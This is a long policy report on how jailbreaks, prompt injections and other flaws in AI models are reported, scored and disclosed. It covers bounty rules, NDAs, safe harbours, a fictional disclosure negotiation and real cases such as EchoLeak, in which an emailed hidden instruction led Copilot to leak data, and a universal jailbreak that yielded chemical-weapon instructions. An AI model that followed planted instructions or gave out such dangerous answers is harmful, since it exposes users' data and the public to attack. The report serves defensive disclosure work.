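Google's bounty for AI products, launched in October 2025, pays up to $20,000 but excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment problems, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google may still accept some prompt injections. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025), published three months earlier, listed certain "prompt attacks" among the abuse-related flaws Google accepted.

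Google directs people with jailbreaks to the feedback tools in its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them, they found a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe", and a form for content that breaks the law in the user's country. They received no acknowledgement after using the button, and Google states that completing the form does not guarantee any action. Neither tool let them describe the jailbreak method, so Google could learn that one answer was bad but not that the same method would produce many others.

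In December 2024 Microsoft limited its Copilot bounty to technical vulnerabilities. It offered up to $30,000 for critical flaws that let an attacker manipulate a model or how it processes a request, or that reveal information through the model's answers. Piao and colleagues count Microsoft among the most active supporters because it publishes a separate severity table for AI flaws and has revised its AI terms more often than any other vendor. This makes rewards easier to predict for flaws that Microsoft accepts, but it doesn't help someone whose jailbreak is out of scope.

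The Future of Life Institute found that Meta restricts its bounty to privacy and security problems, such as training data extraction. Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in August 2026 that Meta still excluded jailbreaks.

SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, pays up to $20,000 for a critical software flaw. In a contact file valid until June 2026, xAI asked people to send jailbreaks and prompt injections to a safety email address instead. The file included no promise to respond to those emails and no rules on publishing. It also capped the company's liability to bounty participants at $200.

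A researcher can also sell a jailbreak to 0DIN, which accepts flaws in many companies' models. Its *Program Scope* offers $500 to $1,000 for bypassing a model's safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI have far higher top rewards, but they pay them only for universal biological jailbreaks and only to people they have approved.

### Does a fixed flaw leave a public record?

Software companies often publish an advisory with a CVE number when they fix a serious vulnerability, but AI companies seldom do this for flaws in their models. OpenAI can issue CVE numbers for its own products, and generally does so for important, exploitable flaws in software it distributes (OpenAI, 2025). It does not issue them for jailbreaks, and generally does not issue them for flaws on its own servers.

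The second exclusion covers much of what could go wrong in ChatGPT, because OpenAI runs the service itself. The exclusion makes some sense, since the main use of a CVE number is to alert users that they need to install a patch, and they have nothing to install when OpenAI repairs its own servers. But users might still want to know that a flaw could have let someone read their email before OpenAI fixed it.

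OpenAI lets reporters publish, but it asks them to keep their findings confidential until it has a fix or a sufficient safeguard, and then agrees on a timetable with them. Under its bounty rules in July 2024, OpenAI aimed to authorise publication within 90 days of receiving a report. The November 2025 policy sets no such target, so a reporter now has weaker grounds to object if OpenAI takes a long time.

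The NDAs in bounty programs for biological jailbreaks usually prevent even the reporter from describing a finding publicly. Outsiders must therefore rely on what providers choose to publish, and cannot tell how many universal jailbreaks the programs have found or how long each one worked.

### The case against indefinite NDAs

Barton-Cooper and Gleave mainly object that the NDAs have no end date. An ordinary embargo ends on a set date, and researchers may tell other affected parties privately before then. The biological bounties instead require researchers to stay silent until the provider consents, which may never happen.

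Limits on sharing reports are a particular problem for jailbreaks that work on several companies' models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is unclear whether a participant may report a jailbreak to a second provider after submitting it to the first. In its policies for software flaws, Anthropic promises not to restrict reports to other organisations, but the published terms of the biological programme contain no matching exception. A careful researcher would have to ask permission to warn a competitor, and wait for an answer while the competitor's model remained vulnerable.

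Katie Moussouris, who wrote Microsoft's 2010 announcement on coordinated disclosure and later built its first bug bounty, objects to NDAs for ordinary software too. She asks why anyone would sign one "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them", especially when the organisation may not pay. Participants in the biological bounties may also go unpaid, because the provider decides whether a jailbreak qualifies. A researcher whose jailbreak is rejected gets no reward and has still given up the right to publish.

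NDAs may also deter the researchers that providers need most. When OpenAI announced its GPT-5.5 bounty, many commenters on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, objected to the NDA. One wrote that the work matched their interests but that signing was too much to ask. These comments don't show how many skilled researchers stay away. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that many jailbreakers publish on X instead, where the provider and attackers learn of the technique at the same time.

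### The case for keeping some things secret

To prove that a jailbreak for biological weapons works, the researcher's report has to include answers that could help someone make a weapon. Those answers remain dangerous after the provider blocks the prompt. Anthropic's test questions are also sensitive, because they show which information its experts consider most useful to an attacker.

The method may also stay useful, because the underlying weakness usually remains in the model after the provider blocks the reported prompts. Anthropic therefore has a reason to include "resolved" jailbreaks in its NDA, since "resolved" often means only that the known versions no longer work.

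Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks also takes secrecy into account. A technique gets the lowest score for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and the highest if it is public. By this measure, publishing a jailbreak that still works makes it more dangerous.

These arguments justify keeping the answers, the test questions and any working prompts secret, possibly forever, but they don't justify preventing a researcher from saying that a universal jailbreak existed, that the provider took six weeks to block it, or that two other models had the same weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an NDA that would protect full prompts and harmful answers but let the researcher describe the work in general terms after a fix or a set period. It would also allow reports to governments and other affected providers.

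Anthropic's cyber channel shows that a provider can work without an NDA, though it does not prove that the same terms would suit biology. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference better than the level of risk does, because Anthropic opened the cyber channel after its clash with the government. The timing supports their view, but the subjects also differ in a way that could justify different terms. Many companies can use details of a cyberattack to protect their networks, but few people can use details of a biological weapon for defense. That would be a reason to withhold the technical content in biology for longer, but not to withhold the fact that a safeguard failed.

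### What can happen to someone who tests a model

Researchers take a legal risk before they have anything to report. Providers' usage policies forbid attempts to get harmful answers, so testing for a jailbreak usually breaks the rules a researcher accepted when opening an account. The provider could ban the account and, in principle, sue.

In 2024 Shayne Longpre, who later worked on FLARE-AI, and other researchers asked AI companies for a safe harbour. Companies would promise not to sue people who test their systems in good faith and not to suspend their accounts. The promise on suspensions matters more in daily work, because a provider's monitoring can't easily distinguish a researcher who tries fifty jailbreaks from a criminal who does the same.

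Companies have partly adopted legal safe harbours. Piao and colleagues found a safe-harbour clause in 67% of the policies that mention AI, but in only 18% of the others. These clauses protect only the work their policies cover, and many companies exclude jailbreaks from those policies.

Anthropic's terms leave it unclear whether people who report jailbreaks are protected from legal action. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic promises not to take legal action over research that follows the policy, but lists adversarial testing of its models among the things the policy does not cover. It still invites people to email it jailbreaks. Someone who does so could reasonably expect Anthropic not to sue them, but the policy doesn't clearly guarantee this, and it doesn't rule out banning their account.

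OpenAI's July 2024 rules were clearer. They excluded jailbreaks from its bounty but extended its safe harbour to research on model issues, provided the research followed the policy. A company can therefore decline to pay for a type of report and still protect the person who sends it.

AI companies have mostly given protection from bans to people they select. Participants in Anthropic's biological bounty attack a version of the model set aside for this, and OpenAI switched off bans for the UK's AI Security Institute. Independent researchers have to use ordinary accounts and hope the provider recognises their good faith.

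Safe harbours also have conditions that affect disclosure deadlines. Anthropic protects only reports that are "unconditional" and free of threats, and it alone decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. Mentioning a planned publication date should be safe, because Anthropic asks reporters to state any plans to publish. But publishing on that date without Anthropic's written permission would break the policy, and the researcher could lose its protection. A reporter who sets a 90-day deadline, as Project Zero does, may therefore have to choose between meeting it and keeping the safe harbour.

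A company's promise binds only that company. A prosecutor can still bring a case, and another company can still sue if the researcher's test also touched its systems. Anthropic's promise is subject to the law and excludes people who live in countries under US sanctions.

State AI legislation has done little for outside testers. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, protects certain employees of AI developers who report serious dangers, but it doesn't give the same protection to an independent researcher who finds the same danger through an ordinary account. SB 3444, another state bill, would have limited developers' liability for mass harm caused with advanced AI. OpenAI testified for it in April 2026 but later backed away from that position after public criticism. Anthropic opposed the bill from the start.

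### Why a provider might prefer not to know

Legal risk may discourage a provider from answering reports. If a provider records a warning about a jailbreak but does nothing, and someone later uses the jailbreak to hurt people, the victims' lawyers could use the record to argue that the provider knew of the danger and was negligent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that "creating such a record might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". They suggest that this fear, as well as a shortage of staff, may explain why some reports receive no reply.

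They have no direct evidence that any provider has ignored a report for this reason. OpenAI's support for SB 3444 shows that it cared about liability, but not that its staff leave emails unanswered on purpose. Ignoring reports on purpose would also be risky, because the reporter keeps a copy of the message and the provider may later have to explain in court why it did nothing about the warning.

The incentive is probably stronger before a report arrives. A company that publishes no address for reporting jailbreaks receives fewer written warnings and can more plausibly say it did not know. An NDA reduces the risk in another way, since the provider gets what it needs to fix the flaw while the reporter promises not to tell anyone the flaw existed.

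## How is the disclosure window for a model flaw set and negotiated?

A reporter who has signed no NDA can set a publication date without asking the provider. Negotiating is still worthwhile because only the provider can repair its safeguards, search its logs for earlier misuse and promise not to ban the reporter's account. The provider usually wants more time, a look at the draft and some assurance that the reporter won't publish working prompts. There is no settled procedure for negotiating disclosure of model-level flaws, so the terms depend largely on what each side can offer or withhold.

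### First contact and acknowledgement

Suppose Mina, the researcher from the TLP example, finds a second jailbreak in the model made by the fictional company Alder. It works in roughly three attempts out of ten, and she reports it on 1 March. She should keep a copy of that message, because her disclosure window starts on the date she sent it. A useful first report identifies the model and version, gives the number of attempts and successes, and mentions any sign that somebody has already used the jailbreak to do harm. Longpre and Appel proposed a standard form for such reports in March 2025, along with a checklist for the people who write them. Mina can wait to send the prompts until Alder gives her a secure way to do so.

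Mina can also ask to speak to the people who maintain the safeguards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave often found no clear route to those teams and had to approach people they knew there, which most researchers can't do. Alder can ask her to stop testing, delete any dangerous answers and tell nobody else for now. Alder needs her method, but it can close her account and may withdraw its safe harbour if her report looks like a threat, so she should keep her planned publication date separate from any request for payment.

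Once Alder acknowledges the report, Mina should ask for a named contact and a date by which someone will test the prompts. An automated reply shows only that the address works. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply when he emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak in October 2025. The disclosure window can keep running while a provider is silent, so a provider that ignores a report may be using up its own repair time. If Alder doesn't reply, Mina can write again or ask a coordinator to approach Alder for her.

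### Reproducing a result that varies

Alder tries Mina's prompt once and gets a refusal. Alder learns little from this, because Mina's jailbreak works only 30% of the time, so a single attempt fails 70% of the time. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Alder would need nine attempts for a 95% chance of seeing Mina's jailbreak work. For a jailbreak that works 1% of the time, it would need 299.

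Mina should therefore report a rate, such as 31 successes in 100 attempts, and ask Alder to make a stated number of attempts before it rejects the report. Alder can ask for complete transcripts, the times of her attempts and her account name so it can find the conversations in its logs.

Those logs give Alder an advantage because it can tell which versions of the model and classifier Mina was using, and she may not know. If Alder changed the classifier the day after her test, the jailbreak may now fail for everyone, but an outsider would find it hard to tell whether it had been blocked or was failing by chance. Mina can protect herself by keeping dated recordings or asking another researcher to repeat the test.

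### Agreeing on severity and a date

Mina and Alder then have to decide how serious the jailbreak is. A high rating can bring a bounty, more staff and an earlier repair. Alder can ask for evidence that the model's answers were accurate and would help somebody who already knew the subject. Mina can ask which criteria Alder applied and why it rated the jailbreak lower than she did. She may not persuade Alder. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models before release for many developers, and he and Barton-Cooper report that companies listen to its findings but contest their severity. If Mina and Alder can't agree, she can publish both ratings, and the disagreement doesn't have to delay disclosure.

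Mina proposes 30 April, 60 days after her report. Before Alder accepts, the two need to agree on what it should have done by then. Alder can block her prompts much sooner than it can redesign its safeguards, so it would be sensible to give each task its own date and tie publication to the earlier one. They should also agree on what would end the wait early, such as evidence of attacks or a post on X that describes the same technique.

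Alder's main leverage is that it alone decides when to update the safeguards. Mina's is that she can publish, but that threat is weaker than it would be if she had found an ordinary software bug. If the jailbreak helps people make weapons, publishing it in full could hurt people outside the dispute, and Alder may not believe she would do it. She can more credibly plan to publish the fact that the jailbreak exists, how often it works and how long Alder has known, without including any prompts. Even that may help a capable attacker work out where to start looking, though it reveals far less than the method would.

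### Extension, retest and publication

On 20 April Alder asks for three more weeks because its new classifier blocks too many harmless questions. Mina can ask for test results that show this, a new fixed date and a temporary measure, such as switching off the product feature that makes the jailbreak most useful. If she refuses the extension, the original date stands. An extension with no end date would leave her little leverage and make the arrangement resemble the indefinite NDAs in the biological bounties.

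When Alder says it has fixed the problem, Mina should test it again, with more attempts than she needed at the start. Suppose she tries ten times and fails every time. That would happen only about 3% of the time if nothing had changed, so Alder has very probably changed something. But a jailbreak that still worked a quarter of the time would also fail in all ten attempts about once in every eighteen sets of ten. She would need about 300 failures in a row to be reasonably confident that the success rate had fallen below 1%. Alder may have to exempt her account from bans during this testing, because otherwise she could mistake a block on her account for a repair.

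She can also hold back some of her prompts at first. If she gives Alder 40 of her 50 prompts, Alder can train its classifier only on those. If the other ten still work at the retest, the classifier has probably learned to recognise particular wording rather than the technique. Alder could reasonably object that it would have repaired the weakness sooner with all 50, so Mina should hand over the rest after the retest.

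Before publication, Alder asks to read the researcher's draft. It can correct mistakes, ask her to remove dangerous details, and object to her publishing anything it told her under a restrictive TLP label. She doesn't have to accept changes to her own findings, but she can offer to print Alder's reply beside them. She can also ask Alder to confirm when the flaw was reported and fixed, which would give readers a better account than either side could provide alone.

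The two of them can then publish on the same day. If the jailbreak still works, Mina might publish a warning without the method, or wait if the warning itself would help attackers more than users.

### Transluce's 60-day limit

An evaluator that regularly reports flaws can settle many of these points before it finds one. Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, did so in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of 27 August 2026. The policy sets a general 60-day limit for security vulnerabilities but no fixed window for behavioural flaws.

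To count as a security vulnerability, a flaw must be reproducible, clearly defined and widely agreed to be undesirable. It must meaningfully help malicious people cause concrete harm in the near term, and it must have a specific technical fix that the developer could feasibly make. Ordinary cybersecurity flaws generally qualify, but Transluce includes only a "small minority" of weaknesses in safeguards. These are the most severe and widely recognised ones, such as universal jailbreaks and jailbreaks that get a model to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

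Transluce generally tells the developer about a model flaw before telling the public, especially when there is evidence that this will reduce harm. If the system is publicly available, Transluce generally publishes within 60 days of notifying the developer. The two can agree to extend this deadline if the developer is making a good-faith effort to repair the flaw. The policy doesn't define good faith, but a developer with test results and a revised timetable would presumably have a better case than one that had only acknowledged the report.

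Transluce's maximum of 60 days is longer than CERT/CC's 45 and shorter than the 90 that Project Zero still allows for software. Transluce can publish sooner, but its policy has no separate seven-day rule for flaws that attackers are already using. The policy also sets no extra waiting period after a repair, which a model running on the provider's own computers wouldn't need.

Transluce lists universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities, but its definition of a security vulnerability also requires a feasible fix. A provider could argue that no specific fix exists for a particular jailbreak. If Transluce agreed, the jailbreak would no longer meet the definition and the 60-day limit might not apply. But the provider might gain nothing, because Transluce doesn't guarantee advance notice of flaws that aren't security vulnerabilities.

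Behavioural flaws include flattery of users, deception, manipulation, hate speech, poor responses about mental health and sexual grooming of minors. They also include a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested, which can make the results misleading. Transluce decides case by case whether to publish such a flaw and whether to tell the developer first. It considers whether a specific fix is feasible, whether the developer is likely to make it within a reasonable window, and whether secrecy would help or harm the public in the meantime. For instance, an attacker may gain little from learning that a chatbot encourages users' delusions, but a parent who knows this could choose a different chatbot.

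Transluce reserves the right to depart from these rules in several situations:

- It can withhold information that would foreseeably do more harm than good, such as details that help someone make chemical or biological weapons. This applies especially to open-weight models and other systems that nobody can feasibly patch. It may give the developer more detail than it gives the public.
- It can keep back some attack prompts so that it can later check the repair, as Mina did.
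- It may give no advance notice to developers that lack a reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour, or that have repeatedly retaliated against researchers.
- A binding agreement, such as an NDA signed in return for special access, may prevent it from following the policy. Transluce then promises to follow the spirit of the policy as far as the agreement allows.
- It may remove sensitive personal information.

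Transluce's rule on uncooperative developers gives it some leverage before it has found a flaw, because a provider gets early warning only if it offers researchers legal protection. Providers often limit that protection to researchers who follow their disclosure rules. An independent researcher could adopt Transluce's rule, but would have less money for a lawyer if the provider sued.

### AEF-1 and the practice of other evaluators

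Transluce wrote its policy to comply with AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Under Requirement 5.4, as Transluce describes it, evaluators must publish and implement a responsible disclosure policy for vulnerabilities they discover during such evaluations. The description doesn't specify a number of days, so evaluators with 30-day and 120-day windows could presumably both comply if they published and followed their policies.

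This still helps a provider, which can read the evaluator's terms before granting access instead of learning of a deadline when the first report arrives. It would help less if two evaluators separately found a flaw that affects several companies and their policies set different dates.

SecureBio, which assesses biological risks from AI and also follows AEF-1, has additional rules on what it publishes. It withholds protected intellectual property and dangerous information, which it identifies using the refusal set in BioTIER, a biosecurity standard, or by consulting experts from universities, civil society and governments. Developers may not redact its results "to conceal performance or unfavorable findings". If SecureBio redacts something, it states whether this materially affects its conclusions. These rules address the review of a draft more directly than a time limit does, because a report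 published on time is of little use if the provider has removed its main finding.

A provider whose model is tested before release has its own reason to finish any fixes by the release date. When UK AISI tested GPT-5's safeguards, the public couldn't yet use the model, so there were no existing users for a disclosure window to protect. If a weakness remains at release, someone still has to decide when to make it public, and the institute has less leverage once the provider has launched the model.

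### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

Mina and Alder could settle their argument about severity more easily with a shared scale. In software security, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by FIRST, scores vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. In July 2026, after a dispute with the US government over a jailbreak of Fable 5, Anthropic proposed a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Anthropic explicitly modelled it on CVSS and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners.

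The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. The assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds the scores to get an initial level.

| Axis | What it measures | What gives a low score | What gives a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | No gain over existing tools | Expert-level output, or a significant acceleration of experts' work, with severe consequences if misused |
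| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on | It works on only one vulnerability | It works across many different attacks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the known technique into a working attack | The attacker has to do much of the work | The model does most of the work |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

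Capability gain matters most, because a jailbreak that scores zero on that axis is rated CJS-0 without further scoring. The gain depends partly on the quality of the output. If a jailbroken model lists 100 supposed vulnerabilities and only two are real, an attacker needs expertise to find those two, so the list provides a smaller gain than 100 real vulnerabilities would. Ease of weaponisation concerns skill at prompting a model, which a good hacker may lack and a poor one may have.

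Anthropic can raise the initial level but can't lower it. It might raise the level if, for example, the model produces one exceptionally dangerous result or several open findings are more dangerous together. These rules prevent a narrow jailbreak from being rated too low just because it works on a single target. If that target is a new critical flaw in software that much of the world uses, one success could cause serious damage.

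Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a vulnerability made public in December 2021 in Log4j, a component that many programs use to record events. Two of its examples imagine that somebody jailbroke a model that month and used it to find Log4Shell when no other tool or model could, which would have been a serious jailbreak. In a third example, somebody jailbreaks a model today and it does the same thing. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak drops to CJS-0.

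A severity rating can therefore go out of date during a disclosure window. Mina's jailbreak might rate highly in March if it lets people find bugs that only Alder's model can find. If two freely available models can find the same bugs by May, the rating should fall, and there will be less reason to delay disclosure. Mina and Alder should score the jailbreak again before they agree on an extension.

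### How publication changes the score

If Mina publishes her jailbreak while it still works, the discoverability axis could raise its rating, perhaps by a whole level. Alder could then argue that she turned a medium jailbreak into a high one, and she could reply that the weakness was there all along and that Alder had 60 days to repair it. Both could be right, because the scale measures the risk at a given moment, not who is to blame for it.

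Unlike Anthropic's score, the CVSS base score describes the vulnerability itself and doesn't rise when somebody publishes an attack, although a separate optional measure can account for publication. Anthropic's approach gives a better picture of the immediate danger, but it makes the initial rating less useful in a negotiation. A provider can cite a confidential jailbreak's low score as a reason to work on something else, even though confidentiality was supposed to give it time for the repair.

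The draft is also ambiguous about jailbreaks that are easy to find but still confidential. They seem to qualify for a full score because anyone could find them, but also for a zero because a trusted reporter has told nobody else. The higher score is more sensible, because another researcher could find the same technique at any time even if Mina stays silent.

### Does a high score mean a shorter deadline?

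Anthropic's draft explains how to score a jailbreak but doesn't set a response time for any level. The company's new policy for software bugs does set a shorter deadline for serious ones.

Under that rule, the jailbreak that needs the most time to fix might get the shortest deadline, because Anthropic can raise the level of a jailbreak that is slow to fix. A more workable rule would tie a high score to fast interim action, such as restricting access or warning other affected companies, and set the publication date separately. The provider would have to act quickly on a dangerous jailbreak, but the reporter wouldn't have to publish it before anyone could block it.

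The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body through which leading developers already exchange jailbreaks, proposed its own framework in November 2026. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) describes it as a CVSS-style rating system that considers capability gains, scope and how easy a jailbreak is to deploy, which closely match three of Anthropic's axes. The clearest change is that the scale comes from a body whose members include OpenAI as well as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so a rating could come to mean the same thing at competing companies.

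The three measures Ferreira lists don't include discoverability. If the Forum has left it out, publication alone would no longer raise a jailbreak's rating. It is also unclear whether the Forum attaches response times to its ratings. Without them, two companies could agree that a jailbreak is critical and still take very different amounts of time to fix it.

### Companies that grade themselves

A common scale still leaves open who should apply it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that companies grade jailbreaks of their own models, often by criteria that nobody outside can see, and that one company's most severe jailbreak might be of little concern to another. They also think companies have a reason to give low severity grades, because a company that boasts of withstanding outside testers would damage its reputation by acknowledging a universal jailbreak.

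Reporters have the opposite incentive, because a higher grade can bring more money and attention. A provider may also know things that justify a lower grade, such as how quickly its monitoring detected the attempts. Neither side is an ideal judge, but the provider makes the final decision on the grade in its own programme.

Publishing the criteria would reduce this problem. Mina could check that Alder had scored each axis and hadn't lowered the initial level. She might still disagree with Alder about capability gain, which requires a judgment about what attackers can already do with other tools. The CJS scale covers only cyber jailbreaks, so it wouldn't help her challenge a low grade for a jailbreak that produces instructions for a biological weapon.

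Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to publish criteria detailed enough for an expert in the field to apply, and to let reporters appeal to an independent expert. A company could overrule the expert only with its leaders' approval, and would have to include the decision in published statistics. This seems proportionate because it leaves the company in charge of its model while showing whether it repeatedly grades flaws too low, and it lets reporters appeal without threatening to publish the jailbreak. But the expert would have to work fast, or the appeal could use up most of a 60-day window.

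### Evaluators with inside access

Mina works from outside, so Alder can ask her to remove or delay something but can't require it unless she has agreed to give Alder that right. Evaluators who work inside a provider see more, and in return they accept limits on what they publish.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates the most capable AI models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members use company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their published conclusions. But it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

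Anthropic argues that it can't make all its safety information public, because some would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing power and training. Evaluators can instead examine this information and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Anthropic also wants them to hold no shares in the company they evaluate and not to depend on it financially. An evaluator that needs the provider's money would find it harder to refuse a disputed change to a draft.

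Two METR reports from 5 November show how such redactions can work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR freely shared its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

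METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended significantly on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, although METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

Redaction rights didn't prevent METR from publicly disagreeing with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

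Neither report was about a jailbreak, but similar terms could restrict a jailbreak report more. If an evaluator found a jailbreak with internal tools, the method, the repair date and perhaps the jailbreak's existence could be non-public information. The evaluator could still announce that something important was missing, but a company building on the model wouldn't know what to guard against. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reports. Outsiders can't repeat a test if the provider has removed details of how it worked.

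SecureBio, which also evaluates Anthropic's models, forbids redactions that conceal unfavourable findings. This limit is useful, but a provider can have two motives for the same redaction. A description of a weak classifier might help a competitor and also embarrass the company that built it, and readers can't tell from a blacked-out paragraph which concern mattered more.

In November 2026, OpenAI reached agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication. Only the request for delay directly affects the disclosure window. A request is weaker than a requirement, but an assessor that hopes to keep its access may be reluctant to refuse.

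Transluce's policy allows such an agreement to override its usual limit. For example, Transluce would generally publish a universal jailbreak within 60 days if it found the jailbreak through an ordinary ChatGPT account, but if it used inside access, the date could depend on what it had agreed with OpenAI.

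## What happened when flaws in deployed models were reported?

Real reports rarely go as smoothly as Mina's. Three of the six cases here ended with some kind of fix and a planned publication. A fourth report received only an automated reply, and the outcome of a fifth is unknown. In the sixth case, the US government forced two models offline three days after their release.

### ChatGPT's training data, 2023

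On 11 July 2023, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind and American universities, found a way to extract training data from ChatGPT. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November, 90 days later. For about $200 in fees, they extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages of training text, some of which included real people's contact details. Under the attack, ChatGPT reproduced training text 150 times as often as it did in normal use. The training that made ChatGPT a polite assistant had hidden the memorised text without removing it, so earlier tests had suggested that the model hardly ever reproduced it.

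OpenAI had not fixed the model by the end of the 90 days. When the team published, it distinguished blocking an exploit from fixing the vulnerability. A provider can block an exploit with a filter, but the vulnerability here was that the model had memorised the text. In December 2023, the news site 404 Media reported that ChatGPT had begun to flag the team's request as a possible breach of its terms. Early in 2024, engineers at Dropbox found variants that still worked and reported them to OpenAI, which blocked those too.

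The deadline also covered only part of the time users were exposed. The researchers had known of the flaw for 50 days before they told OpenAI, so 140 days passed between discovery and publication. A disclosure window starts when the flaw is reported, so it gives the reporter no incentive to report quickly.

### Part of a production model, 2024

Carlini led a second project with many of the same people, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, which they published on 11 March 2024. A language model's final layer converts its internal calculation into a score for every possible next piece of text. The team recovered that entire layer from two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20 by sending ordinary paid queries through the public API. They estimated that recovering the same layer from GPT-3.5 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's main models, would cost less than $2,000.

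One layer isn't enough to run a copy of a model, so the main damage was to OpenAI's trade secrets. The disclosure probably went well partly because the company that could fix the flaw was also the one it harmed. The researchers got OpenAI's approval before they extracted the layers, checked their results with the company and deleted the data afterwards. The approval also spared them the legal risk that most people who test models take.

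The researchers told every provider they knew to be vulnerable, and several others whose services might be vulnerable to a variant of the attack. OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces before publication. The changes made the attack harder and more expensive but not impossible, and some customers could no longer combine features they had used together for legitimate purposes.

At OpenAI's request, the team left the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo's internal layers out of the paper. Three days later, Matthew Finlayson and colleagues at the University of Southern California, who had independently developed a similar method, published an estimate of it. This is one of the few clear cases of rediscovery of a flaw in an AI model, and it shows that withholding a detail may offer little protection once several groups are working on the same problem.

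### EchoLeak, 2025

In January 2025, the start-up Aim Security told Microsoft about a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a worker's email and documents. An outsider could exploit the flaw, which Aim called EchoLeak, by sending an email with hidden instructions that led Copilot to leak the recipient's data. The recipient didn't have to click on anything.

Microsoft tried to fix the product in April, found related problems in May and finished the fix that month. Aim waited until 11 June to publish, about five months after its report. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and said no customers had been affected. It fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

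EchoLeak was a product-level flaw, in which a prompt injection became dangerous because of what Copilot could read and where it could send information. Product-level flaws ought to be easier to fix, and OpenAI has repaired several within days, but Microsoft took about four months to fix this one. Adir Gruss, Aim's technology chief, thought that was very long, and attributed some of the delay to the flaw being new, since Microsoft needed time to find the right people and explain the problem to them.

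A strict 90-day deadline would have expired around April, before the repair was complete, and publishing then could have exposed every company that used Copilot. But without a deadline, Aim had no fixed date it could use to pressure Microsoft. Microsoft left a better public record than most AI companies by issuing a CVE number for a flaw on its own servers, which OpenAI generally doesn't do. The repair closed this route for getting data out of Copilot, but the underlying model could still follow instructions hidden in what it read.

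### Two universal jailbreaks with no known repair

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported his universal jailbreak of xAI's model, which was potentially far more dangerous than EchoLeak. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, his report to the company's safety address included screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, with redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for building a chemical weapon capable of mass destruction. He received an automated reply and heard nothing more.

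A 90-day window would have closed in January 2026. Barton-Cooper made the report public on 3 August, after about nine months, and described xAI's silence without revealing the method. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether xAI ever blocked it. The company, by then called SpaceXAI, had released newer models in the meantime, including Grok 4.5, which FAR.AI found cheap to jailbreak in July. FAR.AI may not have found the same weakness, but its result suggests that the company had not made its models much harder to jailbreak during those nine months.

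Also in July 2026, a researcher known as Pliny withheld a universal jailbreak. He is best known for posting jailbreaks on X soon after a new model comes out, so this was unusual. There appears to be no public record of a provider acknowledging or blocking the jailbreak. Withholding it kept the method from attackers who couldn't find it themselves, but unless the provider received the details privately, it couldn't train a classifier on them.

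### Fable 5, from release to withdrawal

The best-known case began with a report to Anthropic from Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in the company and offers its models through Amazon's cloud service. Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version that had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's researchers found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards while testing it that week, and that Amazon promptly told Anthropic.

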